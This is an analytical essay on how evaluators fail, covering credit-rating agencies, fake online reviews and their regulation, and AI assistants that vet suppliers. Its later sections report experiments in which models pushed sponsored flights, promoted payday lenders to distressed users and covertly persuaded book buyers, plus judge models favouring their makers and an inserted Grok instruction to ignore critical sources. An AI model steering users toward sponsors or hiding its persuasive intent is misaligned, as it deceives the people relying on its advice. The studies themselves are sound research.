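For most of the industry's history, Moody's and S&P had the market nearly to themselves, and legislators often called for more competition. In *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, Becker and Milbourn (2011) studied how ratings from Moody's and S&P changed as Fitch grew into a serious rival. The two older agencies' ratings rose, became less closely related to the yields that investors demanded, and got worse at predicting default.

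One explanation is that a rating agency, like a vendor tempted to lie, weighs the gain from inflating a grade against the future business it would lose if exposed. An agency protected from competition has more future business to lose, so it has more reason to be honest. Suppose inflating a grade would earn the agency $3 million, with a 10% chance of exposure that would wipe out $50 million in future profit. The expected cost is $5 million, so the agency does better by grading honestly. If a new rival cuts that future profit to $25 million, the expected cost falls to $2.5 million and the agency does better by inflating the grade.

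The finding is disputed. Fitch might have grown fastest in industries where ratings were rising for other reasons. *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Bae, Kang and Wang, 2015) found no relation between Fitch's market share and ratings after accounting for unobserved differences between industries. The effect may also depend on which agency gains market share. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* reports that, between 2000 and 2016, S&P's and Moody's ratings of government bonds were higher after Fitch gained market share but lower after DBRS, a smaller agency, did.

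The effect of a new rating agency may depend mostly on who pays it. Griffin and colleagues cite work by Xia, which found that competition from Egan-Jones, a small agency paid by investors instead of issuers, improved S&P's ratings of corporate bonds, particularly for companies that were hard to assess. Issuers can't reward an agency that works for investors, and investors can use its ratings to see when S&P is being too generous. It therefore seems that more competition lowers quality when raters compete for the favour of those they rate, but that adding evaluators doesn't always do so.

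### The agencies' defence

The agencies said they had made an honest mistake that nearly everyone else made too. Nicolas Weill, Moody's chief credit officer for structured finance, told the inquiry that in early 2007 the company believed its mortgage securities were sufficiently protected against losses (Weill, 2010, *Testimony of Nicolas Weill*). S&P's president, Deven Sharma, told Congress in 2008 that virtually no one had anticipated what was happening. He also pointed out that the SEC had found no evidence of S&P compromising its standards to please issuers. Griffin and Tang acknowledge that the examiners had reviewed more than two million emails and found little beyond a few embarrassing ones.

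They are less persuaded that the crisis was bad luck. Between 2003 and 2005, the prices of one index of corporate debt implied that losses large enough to hurt its safest tranches would occur once in 763 years. Blaming chance alone would mean believing that the crisis was that rare event. The comparison is loose, because the index did not contain mortgages and the investors who priced it could also have been wrong. Fitch's answer to First Pacific is more damaging to the bad-luck explanation, since a fall in house prices of 1% or 2% a year is hardly a catastrophe.

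Others shared the mistake. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission concluded that major firms and investors had "blindly relied" on the agencies, and that financial institutions had too often let mathematical models replace judgment. It also blamed regulators, heavy borrowing and poor management at banks. Four of its ten members dissented. Coval and colleagues also blamed regulators who tied capital rules to ratings, and investors who never asked whether triple-A meant the same for a CDO as for a company.

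Ratings still had value. Between 1920 and 2008, about 88% of triple-A corporate bonds still had that grade a year later. Fitch's historical figures put the ten-year default rate at 0.19% for triple-A corporate bonds, 3.74% for BBB and 27.67% for B, so lower-rated bonds defaulted far more often. The agencies' own models must also have contained useful information about CDOs, because adjustments to those models predicted trouble well. The agencies were reliable on the products they knew, and investors extended that trust to products with a much shorter record.

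### What the reforms changed

According to HousingWire, the SEC found in 2008 that none of the rating agencies it examined had specific, comprehensive written procedures for rating mortgage securities and CDOs.

Section 939A of the Dodd-Frank Act, the American financial reform law of 2010, addressed compulsory reliance on credit ratings. It required federal agencies to replace every reference to ratings in their rules with another standard of creditworthiness. Bank regulators and the SEC did so over the following years. The section doesn't bind state insurance regulators or private contracts, so many investors still have to hold bonds with particular grades. Finding a substitute for ratings is also harder than removing references to them. For structured products, American bank regulators substituted a formula, which frees banks from the rating agencies' errors but gives every bank the same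 formula.

Dodd-Frank did much less to change who pays for ratings. Insurance Journal (2011) reported that issuers still paid for their own and that a Senate panel had proposed that the SEC rank the agencies by accuracy. Another proposal was to have an independent body assign each deal to an agency, so that issuers could not shop for the best rating. The SEC published a study of that proposal in December 2012, and Griffin and colleagues noted soon afterwards that some observers expected little reform to follow. Their paper recommended that agencies publish their assumptions, fees and every departure from the model. Dodd-Frank also called for disclosure of the ratings an issuer had solicited. If investors know that an issuer asked three agencies and published two ratings, they can guess that the third was less favourable.

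Some indirect evidence suggests that supervision helps. The study of government bonds found that DBRS appeared to use a relatively lenient policy to win business, and that stronger regulatory pressure on agencies weakened any such tendency to inflate ratings. Governments are unusual issuers, so the result may not carry over to CDOs.

### Which of these causes could affect AI evaluators?

Shared assumptions can arise without a conflict of interest. AI assistants could have them because, like the agencies, they learn from the same past. An assistant that has only seen a certifier do honest work will accept its certificates until the certifier's standards slip, and so will its rivals. The risks that assistants assess can also be correlated, as the risks the agencies rated were. The brewer might ask about two suppliers so that one can replace the other, and learn that each has a 10% chance of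 failing to deliver. If both buy their steel from the same foundry, the chance that both fail could be close to 10% instead of 1%, and an assistant that vets one firm at a time would not detect this.

A contract could bring back required reliance as easily as a law could. If an insurer covered the brewer's deposit only when a named assistant had approved the supplier, she would want that approval even if she doubted it. Suppliers would start to adapt themselves to win it, and the assistant would keep its influence as long as the clause stayed in the contract, even if its record was poor.

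Lenders adapted to the credit score without paying the agencies to change anything, so suppliers can adapt to an assistant that charges them nothing. Gaming AI models is already a business, and the mortgage case shows a form of it that no filter for manipulative text would catch. If assistants favour firms that answer customer enquiries quickly and have no information about how carefully a workshop tests its fittings, the workshop may move staff from testing to answering enquiries. Everything on its website is true, but an assistant trained on older firms still treats the quick replies as a sign of good work.

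Catering, by contrast, depends on who pays. If the brewer pays for her assistant, its provider has nothing to gain from flattering her supplier, unless the provider also takes money from suppliers, for example through advertising. Becker and Milbourn's result is therefore a poor argument against having more assistants to choose from, as long as they compete for buyers.

Shopping for a favorable rating falls in between. A supplier could ask five assistants about itself and display the most favorable verdict on its website, without paying any of them. If each assistant wrongly approves an unsound firm 10% of the time and their errors are independent, there is a 41% chance that at least one approves it. The brewer can avoid this by choosing the assistant and asking it herself.

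## What does the manipulation of online reviews show?

A review platform such as Yelp, TripAdvisor or Amazon publishes a score made from many customers' opinions, whereas a credit-rating agency publishes its own analysts' opinion of a bond. The platform's software removes reviews that look fake, averages the rest, and determines which firms and reviews a visitor sees first.

An average of many opinions can be much more accurate than one expert's verdict. If guests' ratings of a hotel are independent and typically differ from its true quality by about one star, the average of 100 ratings is typically off by about a tenth of a star. But the ratings are no longer independent if the hotel's owner wrote twenty of them. All visitors to a review site also rely on the same filter and ranking, so a mistake in either can mislead everyone, as a single expert's mistake would.

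Fake reviews move a score less when there are more honest ones. Suppose a firm's honest reviews average 3.5 stars. If it has four of them, like the brewer's supplier, two fake five-star reviews raise the average to 4.0. If it has 100, the same rise takes 50 fake five-star reviews.

### Who gains most from cheating?

*Promotional Reviews* (Mayzlin, Dover and Chevalier, 2014) recounts how an error on Amazon's Canadian site in 2004 revealed who had written its book reviews. Some were the books' own authors and publishers. Researchers rarely get such evidence, and people who write fake reviews try to make them look real, so Mayzlin and colleagues compared two travel sites with different rules instead of trying to identify individual fakes. Anyone could review a hotel on TripAdvisor, but Expedia accepted reviews only from people who had booked at least one night there through its site in the previous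 six months. A fake review on Expedia therefore required a booking and left a credit-card record.

Mayzlin and colleagues collected TripAdvisor and Expedia reviews of 2,931 hotels in medium-sized and large US cities in October 2011. The average hotel scored 3.52 stars on TripAdvisor and 3.95 on Expedia, the opposite of what one would expect if hotels had filled TripAdvisor with praise for themselves. Comparing these averages directly would have been misleading because the sites may attract different people, so they asked whether the gap between a hotel's scores on the two sites varied with its reasons to cheat.

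An independent hotel with a small owner had an estimated seven more fake five-star reviews on TripAdvisor than a chain hotel with a large owner. A hotel next door to such an independent had an estimated six more fake negative reviews than a hotel with no close neighbour. If a hotel had 120 reviews and an average of 3.52, removing seven fake five-star reviews would lower its score to 3.43, while removing six fake one-star reviews would raise it to 3.65. Each fake one-star review moves the score further than each fake five-star review, because an average of 3.5 is closer to five stars than to one.

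Mayzlin and colleagues attribute the pattern to differences in what owners risk. A fake review helps one hotel, but if the fraud comes out, every hotel with the same owner suffers. Suppose a fake review is worth $500 and carries a 1% chance of a scandal that costs each of the owner's hotels $10,000. Someone with one hotel expects to lose $100, so the fake review is profitable. For a company with 41 hotels, like one in the study, the expected loss is $4,100, which is more than the review is worth. When an executive at an Irish hotel, the Clare Inn, was found to have asked for positive reviews, TripAdvisor put a warning on the hotel's page and removed reviews of other hotels in the group.

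These figures are differences between types of hotel, so if chains also post some fakes, the totals are higher. The method assumes that users of the two sites have the same tastes in independent hotels. The researchers controlled for features such as class, age and location, but tastes could differ in ways these controls don't capture.

In *Fake It Till You Make It*, Luca and Zervas used the restaurant reviews that Yelp's software had filtered out as suspicious, about 16% of the total, as a stand-in for fraud. Restaurants with few reviews or poor ones were more likely to have suspicious positive reviews, which fits the arithmetic above. Chains, which gain less from Yelp because diners already know them, were less likely to cheat. Restaurants facing more competition received more suspicious negative reviews. Luca told the radio station WRKF (2013) that competition and incentives explained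 the decision to cheat, and said he was surprised that ethics did not.

This reasoning is partly circular, because if Yelp's filter is harsher on restaurants with few reviews, they will seem to cheat more whether or not they do. Luca and Zervas therefore also examined businesses that Yelp had caught in a sting operation trying to buy reviews, and those cases supported the main results.

### How many honest reviews does a filter remove?

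The 16% of reviews that Yelp filtered doesn't tell us how many were fake, because a filter can miss fake reviews and remove honest ones. Suppose 100 of 1,000 reviews are fake, and a filter removes 80 of them along with 81 honest reviews. It has removed 16% of all reviews, and about half of those were honest. If 160 of the 1,000 were fake instead, a filter that removed 150 of them and ten honest reviews would also remove 16%.

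The same problem affects the totals that platforms publish. If a platform removes twice as many reviews as it did last year, there may have been more fraud, or the filter may have become better or merely stricter. The total also leaves out every fake that the filter missed.

Wrongly removed reviews matter most to firms that have few reviews. A filter that flags reviews by people who have written only one would remove a small share of a popular restaurant's reviews, but it could remove all four reviews of a fittings maker whose customers rarely review anything, and every visitor would then see a page with no reviews.

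### The market for Amazon reviews

Amazon labels reviews from people who bought the product through its site as verified purchases. This makes faking more expensive, but sellers get around it by recruiting shoppers in private Facebook groups. Each shopper buys the product, posts a five-star review and gets a refund from the seller. The purchase is real, so the review can carry the label. If a $20 product costs $5 to make and Amazon charges $6 in fees, each such review costs the seller $11.

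*Exploiting Social Media for Fake Reviews*, by He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, collected data from these groups and followed the products on Amazon. Sellers bought reviews for many kinds of product, including some that already had many reviews and high ratings. This differs from the pattern on Yelp, though some of the high ratings may have come from earlier purchases. Buying reviews was associated with a significant but short-lived rise in a product's rating and number of reviews.

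Sales might rise at the same time for other reasons, for example because a seller buys reviews and advertising together. To isolate the effect of the reviews, He and colleagues used a sharp but temporary change in Amazon's policy, which the sellers had not chosen. They concluded that manipulating ratings had a large effect on sales. One reason may be that fake reviews persuade shoppers who read them and also help the product appear higher in searches. As Proserpio, Hollenbeck and He (2021) note in *How Fake Customer Reviews Do — and Don’t — Work*, platforms such as Amazon use ratings to decide which products appear first.

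Whether fake reviews harm buyers depends on which sellers pay for them. Mayzlin and colleagues describe two earlier theories. In one, makers of worse products spend more on fake reviews, which leads buyers to choose badly. In the other, makers of better products may spend more, so fake reviews act like advertising and guide buyers to good products. The results from He and colleagues favour the first theory. After sellers stopped buying reviews, their ratings fell and the share of one-star reviews rose, as would happen if disappointed customers were describing what they had received.

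Later work by the same group offers a way to catch these sellers without judging the text of any review. Sellers who buy reviews have to get them from a relatively small number of people, so the same reviewers keep appearing together on different products. There is little reason for a kettle and a phone case to share many honest customers. Nautilus' *How Can We Spot Fake Product Reviews* reports that this clustering of reviewers identifies the products with bought reviews with high accuracy.

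### Why honest ratings drift upwards

Ratings can also lose their value when nobody is cheating. Filippas, Horton and Golden (2022) found in *Reputation Inflation* that buyers' average ratings of sellers had risen substantially in five online marketplaces. As a result, Filippas says in INFORMS's *Five-Star Rating?*, "everything looks nearly perfect".

Average ratings rise because most buyers don't want to harm a seller who did a reasonable job. Four stars do no harm when the average is 4.0, but when it is 4.8 they look like a complaint and may lose the seller work, so the buyer gives five. That raises the average further and puts more pressure on the next buyer.

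Some of the increase reflects better service. But in *Reputation in the Long-Run*, an earlier version of the study, Filippas and Horton attributed at least 35% to 45% of the rise in one marketplace's scores to lower standards. When the marketplace added a kind of feedback that sellers couldn't see, raters were candid. When it suddenly made that feedback public, those scores began to inflate too.

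Inflated ratings make it harder to tell good sellers from bad ones. Suppose 80% of customers give a good seller five stars and 40% give them to a bad one. Someone who reads 25 reviews can tell the two apart about 98% of the time. If inflation raises those shares to 98% and 90%, the reader is right only about 82% of the time. A five-star rating is then almost useless as evidence of a good seller, but a lower rating is stronger evidence of a bad one than before, because a bad seller's customer is five times as likely as a good seller's to leave one, up from three times.

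In *Learning from Online Ratings*, Hui, Klein and Stahl (2023) used eBay data to fit a model of how people rate sellers, and found that 25 transactions were enough to predict a seller's type correctly more than 95% of the time. The result depends on their model, but it is good evidence that ratings are still informative even though averages are high.

A seller can also earn misleading ratings from honest customers. *Harvesting Ratings* models a market in which buyers rate value for money. A poor product may deserve five stars at a low price, and the seller can then raise the price. A filter for fake reviews won't catch this because every review is sincere. Later buyers who see the stars but not the old price will expect a better product than they get.

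### Fake reviews and the law

The US Federal Trade Commission's *Trade Regulation Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials* (2024), which took effect in October 2024, bans the sale and purchase of fake reviews. It also bans paying for reviews on condition that they are positive or negative, reviews from insiders who hide their connection, company-run sites that pose as independent, the suppression of bad reviews, and fake followers. According to Crowell & Moring's *Final Rule Announced*, the rule does not forbid hijacked reviews, where a seller reuses one product's reviews to sell a different product.

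National Law Review's *Seeing Stars* (2026) reports that each violation can bring a penalty of more than $53,000. If a fake review earns a firm $50, the expected penalty exceeds the gain once the chance of paying it is above about one in a thousand. Enforcement has probably not made the chance that high. By December 2025 the FTC had alleged a violation in one case and sent warning letters to ten unnamed companies, according to DLA Piper's *FTC issues consumer review warning letters and vacates AI consent order* (2025). In April 2026 it proposed a settlement with the makers of TruHeight, a supplement marketed as making children taller, over fake reviews by employees and rewards for five-star reviews. In October it sued a company that sold help to victims of sexual blackmail, and the suit also alleges deceptive review practices, according to *FTC Sues Digital Forensics Over Alleged Sextortion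 Relief Scheme* (2026).

The largest scheme came to court in May 2026. The FTC alleges that Premium Home Service, a Chicago company, created thousands of online listings for plumbers, electricians and other repair firms that did not exist. According to the FTC, the company gave them false local addresses and fake five-star reviews, and sent callers to representatives who often didn't know whether any technician was available. Some customers allegedly waited for technicians who never came. This fits Mayzlin and colleagues' explanation of who cheats, because an invented plumber has no reputation to lose and the company can easily replace it.

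The company also allegedly used fakes to dilute genuine one-star reviews. If ten customers have each given one star, it takes 70 fake five-star reviews to bring the average to 4.5. A reader who sorts by lowest rating will still find the ten complaints.

British law goes further by making platforms partly responsible. The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 bans fake reviews and requires sites that publish reviews to take reasonable steps to prevent and remove them. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can impose fines under the act without going to court. *Direct consumer enforcement* (Cochrane, 2026) reports that the CMA has opened 20 investigations and, since April 2026, imposed more than £11.8 million in fines. Those totals cover all kinds of consumer cases, including those against airlines and parking companies, so they are a poor measure of action on reviews. The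 CMA (2026) says that consumer law also applies to personal AI agents such as Meta's Muse, which launched in the UK in November. A provider must not mislead people about its agent or leave out key information. It is less clear whether the provider would be liable if the agent repeated a false rating in good faith.

### Reviews written by AI

The FTC's rule applies to fake reviews whether a person or a model writes them, but the agency has retreated from restricting the tools that generate them. In 2024 it took action against Rytr, a company whose AI writing assistant could generate customer reviews. One user had produced more than 83,000 reviews of packing and moving services, although the FTC did not allege that any had appeared online. Rytr agreed to an order to stop offering the service. In December 2025 the FTC set the order aside, saying that the facts did not show a violation and that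 the order burdened AI innovation.

Language models make fake reviews harder to detect by their wording. Mayzlin and colleagues describe an experiment in which people hired to write fake reviews of hotels they had never visited gave fewer details about the building's layout than real guests did. An owner could give a language model the floor plan and get as much of that detail as needed.

But on a site that requires a purchase, the seller also needs accounts that look like customers and has to pay for each review. Even if AI writes the text for free, the $11 review in the earlier example still costs $11. Cheap text therefore helps most on sites that accept reviews from anyone. Counting AI-written reviews also would not show how many reviews are fake, because an honest customer may ask a model to tidy up a complaint, and dishonest sellers can still write praise by hand.

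### What changes when one model reads the reviews?

An assistant can pass on a false rating without reading any fake reviews. If a product has 40 reviews that average 4.0 stars, five fake five-star reviews raise the average to 4.1. All three agents in Allouah and colleagues' mock shop were more likely to choose a product after a rise of that size, and they could not tell whether the extra tenth of a star was genuine.

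An assistant that reads the reviews might do better. GPT-5 and Claude caught most of the manipulation in Bagga and colleagues' product listings, but praise that a seller quotes in its own listing is easier to distrust than the same words under a stranger's name on an independent site. The most useful sign of bought reviews is also in data about who reviewed which products, and an assistant that opens a few public pages sees very little of this data, while Amazon has all of it.

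Summaries can make the problem worse by leaving out complaints. Suppose 48 customers praise a maker of fittings for quick delivery, and two report that the fittings leaked. The summary "Customers are overwhelmingly satisfied" would be accurate, but it would omit the leaks, which a brewer buying the fittings needs to know about. Where ratings have inflated, most of the information is in the rare complaints, which a summary of the majority view leaves out. Summaries could always mention serious complaints, but that would also give a rival's fake complaint more prominence.

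Fake reviews did not make review sites useless, partly because people rarely relied on reviews alone. A diner could ask a neighbour, and a traveller could look at a map or phone the hotel. These checks varied from person to person, so a fake that fooled one buyer might not fool the next. An assistant can do some of them more thoroughly. The invented repair firms typically weren't registered with the state, and an assistant could look up every plumber it recommends, which few people with a burst pipe would do. If one homeowner in ten would have checked, an assistant that always checks protects the other nine as well. But if the assistant never checks and that one homeowner stops checking because of it, all ten are exposed.

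An assistant may also count the same fake more than once. A trade directory might copy its star rating from a review site, and an article might quote the directory. Suppose approval from one reliable source doubles the odds that a supplier is sound. Three independent approvals would raise even odds to eight to one, but three that all come from the same reviews would raise them only to two to one. The brewer could notice the shared origin if she opened the three pages, but she may not see it in an answer that mentions "several positive sources".

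Review sites also depend on customers coming back to report what happened. Those reports lowered the ratings of Amazon products after their sellers stopped buying positive reviews. Someone who gets an answer from an assistant may never visit the review site, and someone whose agent places the order may not think of writing a review. Agents still place few orders, so this has probably had little effect so far. If it reduces the number of honest reviews, sellers will need fewer fakes to change a score and will have more reason to buy them.

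## Who gains power when a few models decide whom to trust?

Vendors who buy reviews or rewrite their product pages influence an evaluator from outside. The company that runs the evaluator can change its verdicts directly, as can a government with leverage over the company, an employee with access to its systems, or an intruder. Each of them can gain more when more people rely on the same evaluator.

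### Advertising and commissions

OpenAI began showing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026. By the end of August they were earning money at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). By late October more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns, and the ads were available in 89 countries, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

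People on the free plan and the cheap Go plan see the ads below the answers. OpenAI says that it labels them clearly and that they don't influence the answers. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) compares this with other companies' policies. Google can show ads above, below and, in some markets, inside its AI Overviews. Meta may use people's conversations with its AI to choose ads for them. Anthropic says that Claude will carry no ads and that advertisers won't influence its responses.

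If OpenAI keeps its promise, the brewer gets an honest opinion of her supplier, perhaps with a competitor's ad underneath. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) reports that one system picks the ads and another writes the answer, so that a fault in the ad system doesn't delay the answer. That separation wouldn't by itself stop OpenAI from giving the answer system the advertisers' names, so users have to take OpenAI's word that it doesn't.

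OpenAI may also move the line between ads and answers. *First Look at OpenAI Ads* (Battelle, 2026) pointed out that the company had reserved the right to add new ad formats and ways of buying ads. By August it had changed its ad rules four times since March and had begun to allow some health and finance ads, according to *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (Southern, 2026). OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced a test of "Sponsored Agents" in September. Someone who clicks an ad can now chat with an agent the advertiser sponsors. If the brewer clicked her supplier's ad and asked that agent about late deliveries, she would in effect be asking the supplier.

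A commission gives a provider a more direct interest in which firm it recommends. In September 2025 OpenAI introduced Instant Checkout, which let users buy products inside ChatGPT, and charged merchants a fee on each completed purchase. OpenAI said the fee did not influence which products ChatGPT recommended. But when several merchants sold the same product, ChatGPT ranked them partly by whether they offered Instant Checkout. OpenAI said this was for the user's convenience.

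Ads can also reach an AI agent through the outside tools it uses. *Ads for Agents* (2026) studies tools that serve ads this way. An assistant could therefore pass on advice that advertisers paid for, even if its own provider accepts no advertising.

### Would a model push a sponsor's product?

*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa et al., 2026) repeated an earlier test of how models behave when their instructions mention sponsors. Twelve models acted as a travel assistant on a website with three sponsoring airlines. A user asked for help getting to Mumbai, and the model saw two flights with similar schedules, a sponsored one for $1,200 to $1,500 and an unsponsored one for $500 to $700. Ten models with downloadable weights recommended the sponsored flight 47% of the time on average, with a range from 17% to 81%. GPT-4o recommended it 45% of the time.

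In another test, Maier and colleagues instructed the assistant to promote payday lenders to a user who described being in financial distress. GPT-4o and the older GPT-3.5 promoted a lender in all 200 trials, and the other ten models did so in 96% of theirs. The researchers counted promotions by searching for the lenders' names, so a reply that warned against a lender also counted. They checked 30 replies by hand and estimated such warnings at under 2%.

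Users had an easy defence against being recommended the expensive flight. When they first asked for a neutral comparison table, which puts the two prices side by side, the ten models' rate of sponsored recommendations fell from 46.9% to 1.0%, and the two OpenAI models' rate fell from 53% to zero. A table would help the brewer less, because the assistant would also fill in the reliability column.

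*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested whether this kind of promotion works on people. The researchers asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book to receive, using either a search page or a chatbot. They had secretly marked a random fifth of the catalogue as sponsored, so people choosing without influence would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time. The table shows how often participants chose sponsored books and how well they identified the promoted books afterwards. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero for identification.

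| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in identifying them |
|---|---|---|
| Search page listed them near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot listed them first, in neutral words | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade and hid its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

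The warning and labels helped people identify the promoted books, but the small drop in how many people chose one could be due to chance. Hiding the intent cut the effect from 41 percentage points above the 20% baseline to 21, but also made the promotion much harder to notice. The chatbot ran on one of five models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and Alibaba, and Salvi and colleagues found no significant differences between them.

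The participants lost little, because a randomly chosen book is no worse on average than the others. About a third of them preferred their book to a $1 bonus. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, that share fell by about 5 percentage points in the persuasion groups. A sponsored supplier, however, could be much worse than its rivals. The brewer might resist persuasion more when her deposit is at stake, or less because she knows less about steel than about novels.

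The researchers wrote the instructions in both experiments, so the results show what a provider could do but aren't evidence that any provider has done it. Any business that builds a product on a rented model can also write such instructions.

### Google's treatment of its own services

There is firmer evidence that a dominant evaluator has favoured itself. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google about €2.4 billion over its treatment of services that compare prices across shops. In 13 countries, Google placed results from its own service at the top of its search pages, in boxes with pictures. Rival services appeared as plain blue links, which Google's algorithms could push down the page. The EU's highest court upheld the fine in September 2024 (Court of Justice of the European Union, *The Court of Justice upholds the fine of €2.4 billion*, 2024). It found that Google's conduct was discriminatory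 in the circumstances of that market, but did not hold that a dominant company may never favour its own products.

The EU's Digital Markets Act is stricter. Since March 2024 it has forbidden Google to rank its own services more favourably than similar ones from other companies. The European Commission's *Case DMA.100193* (2026) concludes that Google Search still does this for services including flights, hotels and games. The decision covers nine services and came with a fine of €460 million, or 0.13% of the turnover of Google's parent company, according to Rijo (2026), in *Google faces cease-and-desist orders on nine services in EU search decision*.

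The decision does not cover AI Overviews, but its reasoning might extend to them. The Commission treated part of a results page as a separate service if it let people compare offers with a view to buying, or if it drew on a selected set of data instead of the whole web. Rijo points out that the second test could cover anything built mainly on licensed data. Some AI shopping answers may be built that way.

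Models can also favour their makers' products without being told to. In Kim and colleagues' study, the judge models did this when they graded weaker models from their own company. The bias came from mistakes the models shared, so it doesn't show that an assistant would recommend its maker's shopping service. But a company could gain from such a bias without intending it.

### How much can a small change in ranking do?

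Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, proposed a way to measure this kind of influence. *Performative power* is a firm's ability to change what people do by changing what its algorithm predicts or recommends. In an example from *Performative Prediction* (2023), a company that publishes traffic forecasts can change the traffic by changing the forecasts. The definition is:

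P = max over *f* of (1/*n*) Σ E[dist(*z*(*u*), *z*_*f*(*u*))]

Here *u* is one of *n* people, *z*(*u*) is what that person does now, and *z*_*f*(*u*) is what the person would do if the firm took action *f*. The distance measures whatever difference in behaviour matters, such as whether the person clicks on a particular link, and E averages over chance. The firm's power is the average change under the action that would change behaviour most. A researcher can therefore get a lower bound on that power by measuring the effect of any one action, without a theory of how the market works.

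*An engine not a camera* (Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt, 2024) measured how much a search engine's ranking affects what people click. More than 80 people installed a browser extension and searched as usual for five months, making about 57,000 searches. For each search, the extension chose at random whether to rearrange the results before the person saw them. Moving Google's first result down one place reduced clicks on it by 42%, or by 66% when the page also had ads or shopping boxes.

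If 300 out of 1,000 people would have clicked on the first result, a 42% fall leaves 174. The search engine's performative power over those clicks is then at least 126/1,000, or 0.126. People's taste in websites hadn't changed, so the whole drop came from how the page was arranged. But a click is a much smaller commitment than a deposit, and the participants may not be typical of Google's users.

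By contrast, listing sponsored books first had little effect in the bookshop experiment. Someone choosing a book to keep has a reason to look further down the list, and a randomly chosen book at the top may have matched the search poorly. The chatbot's wording had a much larger effect than its ordering, so a provider that wanted to steer people might do better to change how its assistant describes a firm than to move the firm up or down a list. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found that ChatGPT already states a first-person preference in most of its product recommendations, so its users might not notice a few more such statements.

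A firm with performative power can also make its own predictions come true. Suppose an assistant warns that a supplier is financially weak, and most buyers heed the warning. The supplier loses its orders and fails, so the warning looks accurate. Hardt and colleagues call this steering and distinguish it from learning more about the world, which is the only way a firm with little power can improve its predictions.

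In this economic model, a monopoly has the most power, particularly if it can treat each person differently. Two competing firms have none if their services are perfect substitutes. For example, if a supplier gains $5,000 from an evaluator's approval, the only evaluator in the market can make it spend up to $5,000 on meeting a pointless requirement. If a second evaluator offers equally valuable approval without that requirement, the supplier will go there instead.

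This protects buyers more than suppliers. The brewer can drop one assistant for another, but her supplier can't choose which assistant its customers use. If half of them use ChatGPT and a third use Gemini, the supplier needs the approval of both, and each keeps that power even though the two compete fiercely for users.

### Pressure from governments

In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", that directs US agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". The second bars developers from intentionally building partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A vendor that breaks these terms and doesn't fix the problem can lose its contract and have to pay for removing the model. In December 2025 the White House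 budget office told agencies how to write the principles into their contracts.

The order addresses a real problem, since models have shown a political bias when rating news sites. But the government that buys the models also decides whether they are neutral, and it has an interest in how their output portrays it. The order covers only federal purchases, but it could affect other customers if a company finds it cheaper to sell everyone the same model.

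Also in July 2025, Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta to complain that chatbots had put Trump last when asked to rank recent presidents on antisemitism. He suggested that such answers might break consumer-protection law and demanded documents. When a few companies answer most questions, an official can put pressure on most of the market by writing to those companies.

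China's government directly controls what public AI services may say. Its rules, in force since August 2023, require providers to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that threatens state power. DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025, often refused to discuss the killing of protesters near Tiananmen Square in 1989. The American order, by contrast, sets conditions on what the government buys, so companies in the United States have much more room to refuse.

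### Employees and intruders

In February 2025, users discovered that the instructions for Grok, the assistant made by Elon Musk's company xAI, included a line telling it to ignore sources saying that Musk or Trump spread misinformation. That one line changed which sources Grok would use when assessing its owner. An xAI co-founder, Igor Babuschkin, said that an employee had added it without approval, and the company removed it. In May, Grok began to bring up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. xAI blamed another unauthorised change and started to publish Grok's instructions. Both accounts of who was responsible come from xAI itself.

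Users noticed both changes because they were crude. A change that made an assistant ignore complaints about one supplier would be much harder to find. An auditor who tested 1,000 suppliers chosen at random from 100,000 would have only a 1% chance of including the favoured one.

How far a change spreads depends on where someone makes it. An edit to ChatGPT's instructions would affect only ChatGPT, though ChatGPT receives half of US prompts to assistants by Comscore's June estimate. An edit to the underlying model would also affect products other companies have built on it, and nobody could find the edit by reading the instructions.

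### How a poor evaluator could keep its users

Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* predicts that AI will soon do much of the work of building tools that help people find out what is true. Anyone with enough computing power could then build a strong tool quickly, and the hard part would be getting people to trust the right one. Forethought worries about *trust lock-in*, in which people keep relying on an evaluator that doesn't deserve it. People adopt tools they trust, and wide use then increases that trust. Someone with an agenda could exploit this by building a tool that only looks neutral. Forethought thinks it more likely that a mediocre tool will gain users early and then promote itself and disparage its rivals for commercial reasons.

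A simple example separates these two mechanisms. Suppose 80% of people use an old assistant and 20% use a better new one, and 10% of all users reconsider each month. If they all compare the two carefully, and 70% of them choose the new one, its share climbs towards 70% and reaches the halfway point, 45%, in about seven months. If half of them instead ask their current assistant, which recommends itself, the share still climbs towards 70% but takes about 14 months to reach 45%. If nine in ten ask their current assistant, it takes nearly six years. Self-recommendation slows the change but doesn't stop it unless everyone relies on their current assistant's advice.

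Imitation can stop a better new assistant from spreading at all. Suppose people who reconsider their choice pick whichever assistant most of three acquaintances use. When the new assistant has 20% of users, the chance that at least two of the three use it is only 10.4%, so its share shrinks.

Forethought also describes *epistemic power concentration*. Whoever has the best tools for finding out the truth could use them to make money or win political influence, and then use those gains to stay ahead. For example, a company whose assistant vets suppliers for millions of buyers might learn which firms were in trouble before their bankers did. Forethought also worries that people will get worse at judging for themselves, which would make them less able to notice that their assistant was poor. Marchal and colleagues warn of a similar loss of skill.

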